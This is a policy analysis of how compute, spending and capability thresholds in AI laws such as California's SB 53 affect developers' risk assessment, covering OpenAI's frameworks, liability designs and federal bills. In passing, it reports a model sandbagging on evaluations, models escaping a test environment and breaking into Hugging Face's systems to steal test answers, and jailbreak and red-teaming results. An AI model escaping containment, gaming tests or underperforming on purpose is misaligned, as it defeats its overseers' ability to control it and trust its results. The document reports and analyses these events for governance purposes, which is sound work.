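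Researchers therefore cannot test for bunching just below the threshold among the models most likely to be dangerous. They also lack a good baseline. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of about 10 and 80. That range is so wide that dozens of developers could stay below the threshold without the total looking unusual.

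The largest companies' spending is a reason to doubt that they are limiting training runs to 10^26 operations. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, assuming an optimistic price for renting chips. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's spending in that quarter, so it would be surprising if the company limited its best model to that much compute.

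### What developers below the lines do

In 2024, some leading developers tested for dangerous capabilities even though their models were below the federal order's 10^26 threshold, the only one then in force in the United States for general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler noted that nobody had officially reported a model above it by July 2024. Some companies had already stated publicly by then that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, and Heim and Koessler cite publications on the subject by OpenAI and Anthropic. Hyperdimensional wrote the same year that the largest companies did substantial red-teaming, or adversarial testing, so a threshold covering only those companies might add little.

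Some developers assessed their models' risks even when the models fell below a legal threshold. But these were rich, well-known companies with safety teams, and they expected to build larger models soon. Their behaviour is weak evidence of what a start-up that never expects to reach 10^26 operations would do.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a capable developer whose latest models would fall outside California's compute threshold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found those models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hijacking means slipping a model instructions that make it work for someone else, and jailbreaking means getting it to ignore its safeguards.

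California's law can't have caused this weakness, because the government tested the models before the law took effect. DeepSeek also had a much more pressing reason to use little computation, since American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. The tests don't show how carefully DeepSeek assessed its models. It may have known about the vulnerabilities and released the models anyway, or it may never have checked. A duty to assess would help only in the second case.

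DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them, including by removing their safeguards. A good assessment therefore has to cover what the models could do without safeguards. Governments can also download the models and run their own tests, so they depend less on the developer's assessment than they do with closed models. But they can usually run these tests only after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

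Researchers would have to compare what developers published before and after January 2026, when California's law took effect, to find out whether the threshold itself reduces assessment. Suppose that covered developers reported tests for four hazards per model in 2025 and six in 2026, while developers below the threshold reported two in both years. The gap would have widened, but only because the law had prompted covered developers to report more. If the developers below the threshold had instead gone from two hazards to one, that would suggest that some had taken the threshold as permission to stop testing.

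Even that comparison could mislead. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments, so their reports could become longer even if their testing stayed the same. If developers below the threshold published fewer tests, the reason might be that they had less money or were publishing less of their work.

Cost is a serious obstacle for many small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive and slow enough to ruin many start-ups. If so, a small developer's thin assessment may reflect its budget more than its attitude to the law. Lowering the threshold would then do less good than providing cheap, ready-made tests. After all, in the experiment by Hoeft and colleagues, a one-cent charge deterred far more people from looking than an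 instruction did.

Comparing how a large company assesses its small and large models would be a better test of motive, because the company has the staff and money to assess them all. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, although it probably used much less than 10^26 operations. If a company tested whether its large models could help with cyberattacks but skipped equally capable small ones, lack of resources would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could make this comparison using the documents each company publishes with its models.

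### Compute thresholds as filters

Defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only as filters. Heim and Koessler want a threshold to help regulators see the risks and to make companies invest in understanding them. They would then use tests of the model to determine which safeguards it needs. They would not make ordinary liability law depend on compute.

Transformer makes the practical case for using compute thresholds as a filter. Regulators can't measure a model's dangerous capabilities without testing it, so they need an easier way to choose which models to test. The alternatives all have problems. The number of users, for instance, is unknown until after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm. Transformer also doubts that companies would hide a large training run, because lying to the government would be a big risk for a business spending hundreds of millions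 of dollars on a model.

The argument works best if the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the models that use the most computation. Transformer could reasonably assume this in 2024, but the evidence since then is mixed. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more computation than most leading models, yet Epoch AI found that it did not clearly outperform the best models from rival companies. Transformer anticipated this problem and suggested either counting the computation used for reinforcement learning or inference, or including models below the threshold that are as capable as those above it. The second change would require developers below the threshold to find out how capable their models are.

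### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on the company. The law might apply to any business that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on computation. They expect this to cover few firms, since they count only five to ten in the United States that build frontier systems. The law's duties could then extend to everything those firms do, including how they protect secret research and guard against an employee sabotaging an internal safety system.

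A company covered by a spending threshold could not escape the law by making one model smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its 2025 flagship probably needed a smaller final training run. A spending threshold would have reflected that growth. According to Epoch AI, most of the computation in 2024 went on experiments, which a threshold for a single model's training may not count.

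California's revenue threshold already partly does this, but a law based on research spending would reach a different set of companies. A well-funded laboratory that has not started selling anything can train a very large model while earning almost no revenue. California would exempt it from most of the duties, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover it because of its research spending.

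Companies could also try to avoid a spending threshold, as banks did with size thresholds. Those near it might move research to a partner or delay buying computing time until January. The largest developers could do little of this, because they need to spend heavily to keep up with one another. But the threshold would miss companies that spend little and still build capable models. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A company-based law would make the leading firms study those capabilities early, but it would not require a firm below the threshold to check whether its own cheaper model had them too.

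## How AI developers behave around capability thresholds

A developer has to test its model to find out whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, so it can't use the threshold as an excuse to skip assessment altogether. But AI laws mostly let developers write their own thresholds, choose the tests and judge the results. That gives them several ways to keep a model below a threshold without making it safer.

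### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. The company identifies ways an AI model could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and then describes the abilities that would make such harm more likely. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

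Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the results with warning scores they chose in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study, such as laboratory trials. The group recommends what to do, and senior management makes the final decision. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards.

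*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. The paper argues that a company would ideally estimate the risk itself and compare it with a limit on acceptable risk, but that these estimates are still highly unreliable. A limit might also tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. Capability tests can create a similar temptation. If a score of 80% triggers expensive safeguards, a company has a reason to prefer a test on which its model scores 75%.

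### How tests can move a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that writes software, shows how much a model's classification depends on the choice of tests. Under the company's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied past attacks that had done severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious software flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested each skill separately and would consider a model High only if it did well on all three tests.

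Under this rule, running more tests can make a developer less likely to recognise a danger. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of failing each test and so appearing safe, and the results are independent. A developer that ran one test would miss 10% of dangerous models. One that ran three, and worried only if the model passed them all, would miss about 27%. If it treated any single pass as a warning, it would miss only 0.1%. However, requiring all three passes also helps prevent false alarms, and OpenAI's reviewers considered other evidence too.

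In one of OpenAI's tests, a model attacks simulated computer networks. OpenAI added four scenarios for the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, bringing the total to 15, and the model solved 12 (80%). It solved 10 of the 11 older ones (91%). Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, solved eight of the older scenarios and none of the new ones, so the additions cut its score from 73% to 53%. If a company adds harder scenarios and keeps the same pass mark, it raises its threshold without changing its published framework. GPT-5.3-Codex still crossed the threshold, and OpenAI had a good reason to update the test, since strong models eventually solve nearly everything in an old one.

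A test's result also depends on how the developer scores refusals. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse a biology question it could have answered. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such refusals as correct answers, so they can't make the model look less capable than it is. Models also sometimes perform worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging, and this could lead even a conscientious developer to underestimate what its model can do. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, reported that the model occasionally sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry.

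### Models that resemble earlier ones

Few companies can repeat every test for every small update. OpenAI's framework covers any release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold with risks that existing safeguards don't address. If the company distils or fine-tunes a new model from one below the High threshold, it normally adds no safety measures unless it has reason to think the new model is significantly more capable. It needs at least some testing to notice such an increase.

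The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, makes a similar allowance. A company can assess a new model less thoroughly if the model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. For example, the company then doesn't need to use independent outside evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, have no other differences from it that matter for safety, and create no new ways of causing serious harm.

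This lighter treatment lets a company save its testers' time for models that are more likely to be dangerous, much as mortgage lenders saved their detailed reviews for borrowers with low credit scores. But if the quick benchmark doesn't measure the ability that has improved, the company will skip the full assessment for a model that needed one.

### Caution when tests are inconclusive

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It was the company's first release with the safeguards for High biological capability. OpenAI adopted them as a precaution, without definite evidence that the system had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it took the same precaution for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold.

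OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but a company determined to keep its model below that threshold might have relied on outside test results to decide otherwise. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a demanding test of multi-stage attacks. The model succeeded 72% of the time at finding and exploiting software flaws, slightly less often than two earlier models that OpenAI had not classified as High.

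OpenAI released ChatGPT agent two months before California enacted SB 53, and GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after the law took effect. It gave both models the more dangerous label, the second time after its framework had become enforceable. Two decisions by one company are weak evidence, but they don't support the prediction that legal enforcement would make developers classify models as safer than they are.

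The precaution was also a fairly small burden for OpenAI. The company monitored more of its users' activity and required people who often did risky security work to verify their identity, but it could still sell the model. OpenAI was less cautious about another consequence that the framework attached to a High cybersecurity rating.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. If it is also good at cyberattacks, it might sabotage the developer's research or copy itself to outside computers. OpenAI's framework therefore called for safeguards against misalignment when the company made large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity capability.

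The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards and so probably broke SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune both the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work for long periods without human direction, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

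The framework's wording favours the Midas Project's interpretation. It lists the misalignment safeguards for a High cybersecurity model without any condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the table's next column, which describes the risk. OpenAI's interpretation is possible, because a reader could reasonably take the safeguards as a response to the risk described beside them, but it is not the natural one. In the model's system card, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and promised to clarify its intended meaning. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use reviewed activity only after it had happened, which would not be adequate for a formal report on these safeguards.

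OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was thin, because the company had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, found the model still making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours. That doesn't prove autonomy as OpenAI defines it, because the testers had chosen the tasks. But OpenAI treated its uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, yet it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that ability well.

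Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the requirement did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have cleared up the wording before the release. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

If the requirement had been clear, OpenAI would have had to delay the release, build the safeguards, or amend the framework and publish its reasons. Because it was ambiguous, OpenAI could release the model and explain afterwards what it had meant. The wording dates from April 2025, so OpenAI can't have written it to evade SB 53. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent review of that version, praises its attention to misalignment but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", since the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. Companies were already making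 vague promises before California made them enforceable. SB 53 gives them a reason to keep the wording vague, although they may also want to improve it to avoid the embarrassment of a public dispute.

### A legal framework beside a voluntary one

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, objects that under SB 53 a company could say it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The company could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its policy.

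Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has gone that far, but both now keep their legal framework separate from their voluntary one. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and added a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Comparing OpenAI's two frameworks gives some idea of what changed after the law took effect.

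| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Models covered | Any release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold | Models that the Californian or European law covers |
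| Hazards with defined danger levels | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Highest cybersecurity level | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack, without human help | Almost the same wording |
| Response at the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

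OpenAI's legal document does not raise the company's thresholds, and it covers more kinds of harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the legal document has a new section on harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. European rules are a more likely reason for this addition than California's law, whose definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation. In the new section, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no danger levels, and prefers watching for manipulation after release to testing for it beforehand. It also describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. OpenAI now writes about more hazards because of a legal list, but it does not yet assess all of them in depth.

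The biggest difference is at the highest level, where the Preparedness Framework contains a promise to halt development. The parts of the legal document on danger levels and safeguards contain only a commitment not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high. If California can enforce only the document that a company designates, the company can avoid enforcement of its most demanding promises by leaving them out of that document. The split may also have an advantage, because a company can set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy without risking a penalty each time it falls short. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which still gives the state some power over the voluntary document.

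Leading companies may not have needed to change much to comply with state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of state laws, EU rules and company policies, found that states rejected the most demanding bills and enacted modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) expected SB 53 to matter more for laboratories that had not followed good practice, and cited xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing, as an example. A comparison that includes only OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore miss SB 53's main benefit.

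### Pledges to stop

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued in a blog post that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments (quoted in Wu (2025), *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and openly dropped a different commitment, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

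Anthropic's change is the clearest case of a leading developer weakening a promise after SB 53 took effect, but the law is not an obvious cause. The pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the company had a separate framework for California. Competition explains the change better, since a company that pauses alone may lose ground to a less careful rival. OpenAI prepared for the same problem in April 2025 with a framework that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical capability model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

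An incident in July 2026 put pressure on OpenAI's promise to halt development. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped an internal test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Several of the year's serious incidents, including this one, happened while developers were testing or training models, when a threshold that applies only at release would have had no effect.

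Several safety experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about this. The first part of the Critical definition is hard to apply to a single break-in, because it requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems. The second part, about new strategies against well-defended targets, fits better, but it is still open to dispute whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the models' strategy was new. OpenAI decides these questions itself, and it would have to halt its work if it concluded that the models had reached the Critical level.

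On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described stricter controls on development, including isolated test environments and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the controls and let the rest continue.

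Whether this honoured the promise to halt development depends on how one reads the framework. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should have treated Astra as Critical and stopped development until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company could answer that its new controls were those safeguards. The framework doesn't specify how complete safeguards must be before work can resume.

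The restrictions nevertheless delayed OpenAI's work and required more computation, which suggests that the company was not concerned only with appearances. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI on 18 August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring used additional computation equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covered.

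Still, the threshold doesn't fully explain why OpenAI slowed down. The company gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons. Three days before the Astra announcement, it had also received a letter from a group of state attorneys general saying it might have violated state and federal law. A company without capability thresholds might also have tightened its security in those weeks. But the threshold probably did affect how OpenAI treated Astra, because it gave staff a reason to restrict a model that had not yet caused harm.

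### What published documents reveal about effort

System cards contain some useful evidence of effort. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that would get harmful answers to all six sample requests past a monitoring system. They found six such jailbreaks. In another exercise, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for individual harmful exchanges that the system failed to block, and confirmed 132. OpenAI published these failures along with the hours, which suggests it wanted to do more than look diligent.

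Hours of testing are a poor measure of its quality, and a law that rewarded them would reward less skilled groups. OpenAI's testers took an average of about 230 hours to find each universal jailbreak, while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten. The two tasks were not identical, and the Institute's method allowed up to 200 attempts at each request, so the times are not directly comparable. But OpenAI itself noted that skilled groups found jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none.

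A company can also run tests and pay too little attention to the results. The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) repeats press reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. These claims warrant some caution because they come from unnamed people and appear in a letter accusing the company. OpenAI did acknowledge on 18 August that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other internal work in which models used tools. Comparing the length of its system cards before the break-in would not have revealed this gap.

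Companies' documents are better evidence of what they tested than of what they decided not to test. If a developer drops a biology test because its model is likely to do too well, outsiders see only a shorter list of tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own practices and disclose their evidence, and governments check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen the system of outside evaluation that these checks depend on. Outside evaluators could learn most from records that companies rarely publish, such as which tests they considered and rejected, and why they changed a pass mark.

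## Legal designs that keep a duty to assess alongside a fixed line

A company deciding whether to drop a test will consider what it could lose by not running it. Under some AI laws and bills, a developer that is below a threshold or has met every listed requirement still has plenty to lose, while under others it would have almost nothing to lose.

In the worked example on liability, a dangerous model caused harm of 100, and a developer had reason to assess its model if it expected to pay more than 25. A developer that can pay in full therefore still has reason to assess its model if claimants would win more than one case in four when it had complied with the law but done no further assessment. Immunity reduces the claimants' chance of winning to zero. A rebuttable presumption reduces it by an amount that depends on what they must prove. Their chance falls least if compliance is only evidence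 of reasonable care.

### A general duty beside specific standards

American workplace safety law has combined specific rules with an open duty since 1970. Its general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, also writes specific standards, such as limits on exposure to certain chemicals. An employer that meets a standard has met the general duty, but only for the condition that standard covers. A factory that keeps a solvent's vapour below its limit can still be penalised for leaving a saw unguarded.

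General Dynamics allegedly knew that the specific standard limiting its workers' exposure to solvent vapour was too weak. OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause, but the commission that reviews OSHA's citations dismissed the case because the standard already limited that exposure. The workers' union appealed and won in *UAW v. General Dynamics* (1987). The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held that an employer who knows a standard won't protect its workers from a hazard must do more than comply with it.

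Suppose an AI law named three biology tests and a model passed them all, but the company's own scientists found that it could help someone make a pathogen the tests didn't cover. Under a similar ruling, the company would have to act on that finding. But a company whose scientists had never checked for other pathogens would keep its protection, because the ruling depends on what the employer knows, so a company with a vague suspicion would have some reason not to confirm it. The same would be true under a negligence rule that considers only actual knowledge.

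Where no specific standard applies, an employer's ignorance of a hazard is less of an excuse, because the hazard also counts as recognised if the employer's industry generally knows about it. OpenAI and Anthropic help make biological risks known across the industry by publishing their tests for them. Under a general duty clause for AI, a small developer below 10^26 operations would find it hard to argue that it had never heard of these risks. The clause would do little about a hazard that nobody in the industry had looked for.

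The general duty also needs a penalty large enough to affect companies' decisions. OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation was about $16,500 in 2025, too little to influence a company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on testing.

### What compliance is worth under state AI laws

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, encourages developers to get outside audits but doesn't require them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

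Compliance is therefore only evidence, and a developer that relied on a narrow audit and missed an obvious danger could still lose in court. The clause mentions that an audit took place but not what it found, so a claimant could presumably use a critical report as much as a developer could use a favourable one.

Earlier versions of the bill offered much stronger protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), describes the March 2025 version as providing civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. Another version, included in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), created a rebuttable presumption that a developer had exercised reasonable care if its model was certified when the injury happened. Immunity would have left a certified developer with no legal reason to look for hazards that its certifier ignored, whereas the presumption would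 still have let a claimant try to prove that a careful developer would have found them.

Texas gives an affirmative defence to developers that follow a recognised risk-management framework, as Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article on how state laws use voluntary standards. An affirmative defence defeats a claim if the defendant proves that it meets the conditions. The best-known framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

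Under the Texas statute, a company can use the defence if it discovers its own violation, for example through testing or through an internal review while substantially complying with a framework. A company that adopts a framework but never looks for violations can't use it. The defence applies only to enforcement by the state attorney general, not to ordinary negligence claims. The Act mostly bans particular intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm, and has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a legislature could borrow its idea of rewarding companies for finding their own violations.

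Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 centred on an open standard. Companies that developed or used "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Meeting the Act's specific requirements created a rebuttable presumption that a company had taken that care. Companies that used these systems also had to align their risk management with a recognised framework, and following one could support an affirmative defence against the attorney general. Fryc reports that a state working group later proposed revisions that did not mention outside standards. These revisions would remove both the requirement to follow a framework and the legal benefit of doing so.

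Courts may treat these frameworks as evidence of reasonable care even where no statute mentions them. Following an industry standard also helps a defendant avoid punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, but Fryc notes exceptions, including a case in which a carmaker had followed industry standards but knew of a remaining danger and neither warned people nor fixed it. Like the *General Dynamics* ruling, this exception discourages companies from ignoring dangers they know about, but it does less to make them look for others.

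### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of individual models, has also proposed a stronger safe harbour than any of these states adopted. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to join would undergo an audit about once a year. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort claims, such as negligence, over customers' misuse of their models.

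Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which don't have to compensate the victims when a fraudster uses the phone. He doubts that a government agency could keep up with the technology and worries that a single powerful regulator would attract lobbying from every industry that AI threatens. He argues that competing private bodies could adapt faster and try different approaches.

A certified developer would still have reasons to look for risks. It could lose its certification, and the safe harbour would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. It would also remain liable if a model escaped its control or caused harm while the developer was using it internally. But if the developer and its certifier both simply overlooked a way for customers to misuse the model, the developer would pay nothing.

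Ball suggests that the protection could end, or weaken to a rebuttable presumption, above some level of damage, such as $500 million. This limit is the most important detail in the proposal for catastrophic risk. If the 100 in the worked example stands for $1 billion, a certified developer with no such limit on its protection would be fully protected and have no financial reason to assess its model for misuse. If the protection ended at $500 million, the developer would be liable for the accident and so would assess the model.

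Developers might also choose the least demanding certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that the government could revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. That would give companies a reason to avoid disreputable certifiers, although officials might hesitate to use a power that affected so many companies at once.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that complying with a federal system should not give developers immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability. ARI says the three leading developers have all abandoned or worked around some of their own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. It wants the government to set mandatory standards with help from developers' experts, and it wants people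 to keep their existing rights to sue.

ARI's position fits Shavell's analysis of regulation that leaves liability unchanged. Ball's exchange is more useful when developers have too little money for liability to influence them, like the poor developer in the earlier compliance-defence example. Federal proposals mainly target rich developers, and giving them a broad safe harbour would probably do more harm than good.

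### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by the start of December 2026. One set of proposals began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they divided most of it into 11 bills. They put the rules on catastrophic risk in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

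The table compares these two texts with a bill under negotiation in the Senate and a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Line | Open duties | Effect of compliance on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $1 billion and $10 billion of AI spending over three years | The largest developers must have an outside verifier judge whether their safeguards are adequate | No safe harbour for developers |
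| Great American AI Act draft | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and undergo audits | No safe harbour reported |
| Senate talks | The most advanced capabilities, with no number reported | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | The most powerful models, with no number reported | Test models, disclose findings and undergo independent evaluation | No safe harbour reported |

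The Great American AI Act draft closely resembles the state laws. It would require a published framework, an outside audit and protection for whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act Proposing Federal Preemption* (2026) reports audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Saxena reports that the draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models.

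The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further by adding a test of whether a company's safeguards are good enough. The test applies to "very large" developers, defined as those that have trained a model above 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether it achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company can't pass just by following its own framework, because the verifier must also judge the framework.

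The verifier reports to the company and the government at least every six months and may recommend corrections. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do about them. This part of the bill fines companies for failing to hire the verifier, give it access, or respond properly and publish its findings, but not for weak safeguards as such. But the company must publish a redacted copy of a critical report, which an injured person could use in court. The government could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

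Smaller developers have lighter duties. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years must publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and have an auditor check each year that the developer follows it. A developer that has spent $900 million must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework, even if it has trained a model with well over 10^26 operations. A laboratory that has spent billions but has less than $50 million in revenue doesn't need one either. Both could still be sued for negligence.

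The three-year measurement period should make the spending and revenue thresholds harder to avoid than California's. Under the bill, the totals are recalculated every month, so a company gains little by delaying a contract from December to January.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act would override the frontier safety duties in California, New York and Illinois but preserve state laws that apply generally. Negligence law should therefore survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill that month so that it would override only less stringent state laws. Her new version would also add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it must be reintroduced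 in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

The Senate negotiators are considering something closer to an open standard. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and a government power to stop the release of unsafe models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. How strongly the duty would encourage assessment depends on whether injured people could sue over a breach and whether passing a government test would count as taking enough care, both of which remain unclear.

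CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft, the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would periodically examine the developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report such a danger. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

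Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This liability could encourage developers to assess hacking risks, though not other harms, without requiring specific tests.

### Moving the line as training improves

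Legislators can let a threshold change as training becomes more efficient. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to aim to set them at a level that covers the developers and models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and hardware.

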